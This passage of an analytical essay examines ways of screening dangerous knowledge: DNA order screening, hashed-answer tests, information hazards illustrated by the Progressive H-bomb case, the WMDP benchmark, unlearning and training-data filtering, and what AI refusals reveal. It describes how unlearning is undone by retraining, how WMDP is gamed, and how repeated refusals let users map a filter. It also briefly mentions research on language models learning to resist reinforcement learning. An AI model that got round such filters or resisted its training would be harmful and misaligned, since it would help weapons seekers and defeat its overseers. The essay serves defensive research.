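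The US government moved partly in that direction on November 5, 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The rule takes effect in stages over 340 days. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to other buyers. The policy could bring SecureDNA more users, but suppliers can choose other tools.

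### Bricman's test with scrambled answers

Scrambling can also hide the answers to a test. An ordinary public test of AI models' knowledge of a subject such as bioterrorism would include the correct answers, which would amount to a guide for attackers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing readable questions with hashed answers, so that developers can still measure what their models know about such subjects.

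The experts who write the test first hash each answer together with its question:

*h* = hash(question, answer).

They send the questions and hashes to an organizer, who passes the questions to the other experts. Those experts answer the ones they can and hash their answers in the same way. The organizer keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match. This lets the organizer check that the experts agree without learning their answer. To use the finished test, a developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers and compares them with the experts' hashes.

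Unlike SecureDNA, a hashmark has no keyserver, so a developer can run the test without asking permission. For the same reason, nobody can limit how often an attacker guesses. Bricman's main protection is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests, one processor core of an ordinary computer takes about a minute per guess. A developer could check one answer to each of 200 questions in a little over three hours. An attacker with a list of 10,000 plausible answers to one question would need about a week to try them all on one core, or ten minutes on a thousand cores.

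The slow hash does not usefully protect a question with only two possible answers, because an attacker could try both in two minutes. Bricman therefore asks for questions whose answers are obscure. The answers must also be unambiguous, since changing one character produces a completely different hash. He suggests asking for the standard name of a chemical. These requirements would rule out many of the questions a weapons expert might want to ask, such as why a procedure fails or which of two approaches is more practical.

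Bricman points out several other weaknesses:

- A model that usually gets a question wrong may still rank the right answer among its first hundred guesses. An attacker could use it to shorten the search.
- The developer marks its own model and could lie about the score.
- A model might know an answer and give a different one. The hash cannot reveal this.
- The questions are readable, so they show which subjects the experts consider dangerous. Hiding the answers may make people more curious about them.

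The organizer could reduce the last problem by adding many unimportant questions as false leads. Bricman acknowledges that this would make the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions mattered, a model could score 90% while missing every important one, or score 10% by answering only the important ones. He considers both cases extremely unlikely.

A hashmark on nuclear weapons would probably have a legal problem too. The rules on Restricted Data forbid officials to confirm a correct guess. A published hash would let anyone confirm one, and the government could not withdraw it once people had copied it.

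An enclave like the one Trask and colleagues tested would hide the questions as well as the answers, but the evaluator would have to trust the hardware.

### Why language is harder to match

SecureDNA and Bricman's test both need an exact match. Comparing hashes cannot show that two texts are similar, let alone that they mean the same thing.

DNA suits this method unusually well. Baum and colleagues start with stretches from controlled organisms, then add up to 10 million variants that might still work. They remove every stretch that also appears in harmless material:

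hidden list = (controlled stretches ∪ variants) − harmless stretches.

Nearly all the controlled viruses they analyzed had thousands of stretches found nowhere else, so plenty remained after the removal. The system can raise so few false alarms without any biological analysis of each order because its designers did that analysis when they made the list.

A similar list of dangerous questions would have to include too many wordings. If a question has ten places where the writer can choose among five expressions, it has 5¹⁰ wordings, or nearly 10 million. A list of that size would cover only one question in one language, and would still miss versions with a different sentence structure.

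Removing the harmless entries would be even harder. A stretch of DNA can belong to a single virus, but most of the words in a dangerous request also appear in textbooks and news reports. The request is dangerous because of how the words combine and what the user wants to do with the answer. Exact matching works better for a few kinds of text, such as standard chemical names, but a filter that looked only for a name would flag a student asking about a chemical's history as well as someone asking how to make it.

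DNA screening is moving away from pure list matching. Laird and colleagues report that US guidelines recommend defining concerning sequences by what they do as soon as this is practical. Baum and colleagues expect exact matching to become less effective as AI gets better at designing new proteins. Deciding what an unfamiliar sequence does is more like interpreting a sentence than looking up a word.

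A language filter has to make that kind of judgment on every conversation. Training adjusts its weights until requests with similar meanings get similar scores, however they are worded. SecureDNA's blinding deliberately destroys this similarity, so a filter cannot simply apply its judgment to the scrambled values. For the same reason, NNSA could not give Anthropic its risk indicators as a table of hashes. Anthropic's staff had to understand an indicator before they could build a filter that recognized it in new conversations.

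The finished language filter therefore contains some of the experts' knowledge in a usable form. A thief could run it on any text and see which topics and details raised the score. By contrast, according to Baum and colleagues, a thief who stole SecureDNA's database could learn some statistical patterns but could not recover the list without the keyservers.

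## What lists, tests and filters give away: the Progressive case and the WMDP benchmark

A thief could learn from a stolen filter, but a filter can also reveal sensitive information while working as intended. To build one, experts decide which subjects matter, write those decisions down and produce examples. The filter then applies the decisions where users can see the results. Any of this could help the people the filter is supposed to stop.

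The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint, and an idea hazard from a general idea whose details a capable team could work out. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which ideas or data are especially potent, even if all of them are already public.

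Attention hazards are the main concern with filters. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and faces a vast search for the best one, so anything that narrows the search helps. Suppose the open literature describes 1,000 approaches to some problem, of which 10 work, and an adversary tries them in random order. With *N* approaches and *K* that work, the average number of tries up to the first success is

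(*N* + 1) ÷ (*K* + 1) = 1,001 ÷ 11 = 91.

If a leaked list narrows the field to 50 approaches that include all 10 working ones, the average number of tries needed to find a working one falls to 51 ÷ 11, or about 5. The list saves the adversary most of the work, even though it adds no facts about any approach.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. He does not conclude that people should stop studying dangers, and he likes to think that such work reduces most risks on balance. His paper catalogues the hazards of information without weighing them against its benefits.

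### An article assembled from public sources

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and little scientific training. He had pieced the design together from public sources and conversations with scientists, because he thought secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. In February the magazine sent his article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that portion. The magazine decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued.

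The government relied on the rule that nuclear weapons information is born classified. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) recorded the government's claim that it could censor even public information that became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The government also said that nobody had published the core of the article before. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the material.

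On March 26, Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on publication. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, so he did not have to decide whether a compilation of purely public facts can be secret. But he gave weight to Morland's skill in compiling the information, which had required recognizing what was relevant and asking the right questions. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry. He feared that it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that fail, just as a shorter list of approaches to try would.

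The judge in the Progressive case knew of no earlier American injunction like the one he issued. He reasoned that a nuclear war would be irreversible, whereas a later court could correct a mistake about press freedom.

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the ban. It pointed out that two mistakenly declassified government reports on weapons design had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, and that newspapers and magazines had printed guesses about the design. Warren rejected both arguments in June, in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and that the press articles contained vague and scattered speculation, while Morland's article was accurate, detailed and complete.

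In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, that included a design he had worked out himself. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in a Middle Tennessee State University encyclopedia, connects the government's decision with such publications. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives another motive in *From classified to commonplace*, writing that the government backed down when it looked as if it might lose, and so kept the born-secret rule intact. No higher court has used the case to settle whether a private writer's compilation can be secret.

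### What the government's objections confirmed

An ordinary reader of Morland's manuscript could not have known whether he was right, but the government's reaction strongly suggested that he was. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *H-bomb headaches* that the article became the standard depiction of the design, apparently validated by the government's interest in it. During the case, scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, wrote to a senator to complain that officials' sworn statements had tacitly acknowledged that the design was substantially correct. The Energy Department classified their letter.

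The cuts the government asked for revealed more than the lawsuit itself. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a set of affidavits that the magazine printed, includes a statement that the basic secret was in the first two passages the government wanted removed, which totaled eleven lines. Anyone who had both the manuscript and the list of cuts would have known where to look. Warren had a similar difficulty in June because, to explain why the ban should stay, he had to discuss in a public opinion which key ideas had already appeared in print and which had not.

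Officials had understood this problem since the 1940s. Wellerstein describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons program, adopted a policy of "no comment" on outsiders' speculation, partly because telling outsiders that they had hit on a secret would reveal it. The policy required consistent silence, but the commission sometimes declined to comment on one paragraph of a text while commenting on another, which defeated the purpose.

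Who makes a statement also affects what it reveals. In 1950 the commission made *Scientific American* cut several passages from an article by Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked on secret weapons research. A month earlier, the magazine had printed equally basic information by a physicist with no access to secrets. A foreign government would have learned something about the results of American research from the same words if Bethe had written them. An expert's label on a public text reveals information for the same reason.

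In 2015 the Energy Department asked Ken Ford, a former weapons physicist, to remove about a tenth of his memoir. He refused, and this time the department did not sue. The History News Network reports that press coverage of the dispute immediately turned the book into something of a bestseller.

People who build filters can learn from these disputes that a well-chosen collection of public facts can be more sensitive than any single fact in it, and that an informed party reveals that something is important by trying to suppress it.

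The damage from Morland's article seems to have been small. Wellerstein points out that no country without hydrogen bombs in 1979 built them during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. He argues that the real obstacles were materials, experience and a large nuclear industry. The case is good evidence about hydrogen bombs but much weaker evidence about weapons that take less industry to build.

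### Questions chosen as a stand-in

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to publish a test of dangerous knowledge without publishing the knowledge. Their test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 concern biology, 2,225 computer hacking and 412 chemistry. Despite its name, it has no nuclear section. The researchers argued that existing tests were private and narrow, which kept outsiders from studying how to make models safer.

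Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They avoided the most dangerous knowledge and asked instead about its precursors, which a person would have to learn first; its neighbors, which are similar but less sensitive; and its components. A model that fails these questions probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too, but passing doesn't show that it could combine the facts into a weapon.

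The researchers then looked for questions too sensitive to publish. They dropped any question an expert flagged, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls. This removed 122 biology questions, or about 7% of the biology set if nothing else was cut.

Li and colleagues kept the 122 questions as a private test to see whether the public questions were a good stand-in. Two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the researchers tried to remove the models' dangerous knowledge. This is useful evidence that a shareable test can track an unshareable one. But a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and the same people wrote both sets of questions.

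The public WMDP set has deliberate gaps because the researchers judged they could not openly list every area of risky biology. A filter built or tested only with WMDP would have the same gaps.

Nuclear experts would have had trouble following this procedure. A university biologist can flag a question as too sensitive with little harm, but an official who flagged a nuclear question might confirm a secret to everyone in the project.

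### Removing knowledge from a model

WMDP was also meant to guide "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. The researchers' method, called CUT and later RMU, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. It minimizes

loss = ‖*N*(*x*) − (*O*(*x*) + *c* · *h*)‖² + α‖*N*(*y*) − *O*(*y*)‖².

Here *x* is a hazardous text and *y* an ordinary one, while *O* and *N* are the activations of the original and altered models. The direction *h* is the difference between the original model's activations when it is prompted as a novice in the subject and when it is prompted as an expert. The first term pushes the altered model's activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice, and the second keeps its activations on ordinary text close to the original model's. The constants *c* and α set the strength of each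 effect.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers on four-choice questions, so guessing gives 25%.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| General knowledge | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

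The method removed nearly all the targeted biology knowledge, but it also removed knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues acknowledged that it removed too much. They did not try it on chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of ordinary abilities. In an experiment with another model, ordinary training on hacking texts restored the lost knowledge, so the method offers little protection once anyone can download and retrain a model.

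### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and elsewhere used WMDP material to do this. They used an AI model to list key terms from 24,453 biology documents that Li's team had collected, then searched every training document for those terms. Any document with two or more of them went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every such document, about 8.4% of the main training set.

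They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without seeing the choices side by side, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

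A filtered model could still answer a question about a dangerous subject if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Most of this biology is published, so a user who knows which paper to read can supply the passage. Filtering is a small obstacle for that user, and the valuable information is which paper to read.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that WMDP is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% in biology, almost as high as the 50% at which they stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore relied on smaller sets. One, with 868 questions, excluded all those that three other models had guessed from the answer choices alone. Li and colleagues had already cautioned that models might have memorized the open-access papers behind many questions, and that a fixed test cannot keep up with new threats.

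Researchers still use the benchmark. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which examines whether language models can learn to resist reinforcement learning, includes it among its tasks. The paper gives the benchmark's size as 3,668 questions, about 500 fewer than the original WMDP paper does.

Anyone can download the WMDP questions, but researchers have to register for the collection of biology papers, even though the papers come from a public database. Li's team apparently considers the selection more sensitive than the individual papers. O'Brien and colleagues showed why it might be. They used the collection to build their filter, then trained the filtered models on it to try to restore the missing knowledge.

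### What a list of warning signs reveals

The argument against weapons filters begins with NNSA's list of risk indicators, which reveals the topics and details its experts find worrying. Most readers would trust NNSA's choice far more than a journalist's. If the list leaked, it could create an attention hazard even though every item on it is unclassified.

One way to give away less is to keep the categories coarse. An adversary learns nothing new from the entry "virology", and Anthropic's chemical constitution refers to treaty schedules that governments publish. But coarse categories also cover a lot of legitimate work. The virology scores in the table show that a biology student would have done about as well by guessing as by using the altered Zephyr model.

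The other reply is to share a more precise list with only a few recipients, as NNSA did. The risk of a leak grows with each company that receives the list. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of a leak within five years is about 10% with one company and about 64% with ten (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Restricted sharing also excludes independent researchers like those who found the faults in WMDP. A bad indicator could stay on NNSA's list for years because so few people are able to notice it.

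### Dangerous examples

A filter also needs examples of what it should catch. The synthetic examples made from Anthropic's constitution are sorted by subject and cover a weapons effort from beginning to end. If the model that writes them is capable, some of the answers will be correct, and the company may not know which, so the collection is a data hazard as well as an attention hazard.

A company can keep the examples secret, or build them from less sensitive neighboring material, as Li's team did with its questions. Neighboring material produces a less exact filter. Keeping the examples secret is safer, but outsiders can't check how the filter was trained. By 2025 several leading developers had said they filtered their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether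 the filtering worked.

In principle the examples could also be deliberately wrong, since a filter only has to recognize the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried something related, but to mislead models rather than to train a filter. They had an AI model rewrite the biology papers with false information and trained their own models on the result. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses in the test rather than learning true facts. Even so, it would be risky to assume that a text is harmless because it contains deliberate mistakes.

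### What refusals reveal

Once a filter is running, users can learn something from every refusal. A person who asks about several methods and is refused only one may conclude that it is the one that matters, much as a reader of Morland's manuscript could have concluded from the eleven lines.

How much a refusal reveals depends on the filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose that one question in 100 on some subject touches on something truly sensitive, and that the filter refuses 90% of those. If it also refuses 1% of the harmless questions, the chance that a refused question is sensitive is

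0.9 × 0.01 ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 48%.

The refusal has raised the user's estimate from 1% to 48%. If the filter instead refuses half of all harmless questions, the same calculation gives 1.8%, and the user has learned almost nothing. The precision that makes a filter tolerable for reviewers and ordinary users also makes its refusals informative to an adversary.

Deliberately broad refusals therefore reveal little about where the line is. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked, a refusal showed little more than that the question was about biology. But the filter also raised many false alarms, and when Anthropic narrowed it to reduce them, each remaining diversion presumably revealed more. Li and colleagues suggest making broad restrictions less burdensome by giving approved users, such as virologists, an unrestricted model. The company then has to verify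 who its customers are and what they intend.

Delayed review is closer to the old policy of no comment. The filter flags a conversation without interrupting it, and a person looks at it later, so the user sees the same behavior whether or not the conversation was flagged. If the company later closes the account, the user may not know which of many conversations was the reason. The drawback is that delayed review can identify a would-be weapons builder only after the model has answered them.

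### Whether to build such filters at all

Filters are easiest to justify when the model has dangerous knowledge, because they replace what may be a full answer, which is a data hazard, with a refusal, which is at worst an attention hazard. Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 can help a novice make a weapon. It's hard to see how a novice could learn more from such a model's refusals than from its answers.

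Removing the knowledge from the model would avoid the need to refuse, but it would not completely hide which knowledge is considered dangerous. A model that scores 65% in college biology and no better than chance in virology has a visible gap, and its developer still needs the same kind of list to decide what to remove.

The case against filters is strongest when the people who wrote the rules know much more than the model does. A filter could then reveal that a subject is sensitive while guarding against answers the model could not have given anyway. If Heidy Khlaaf is right that Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, Anthropic's nuclear filter could have this problem, since it draws on the knowledge of government weapons experts. The filter would probably reveal little if it only monitored conversations, but if Anthropic used it to block them, users could begin to work out what NNSA's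 experts consider sensitive.
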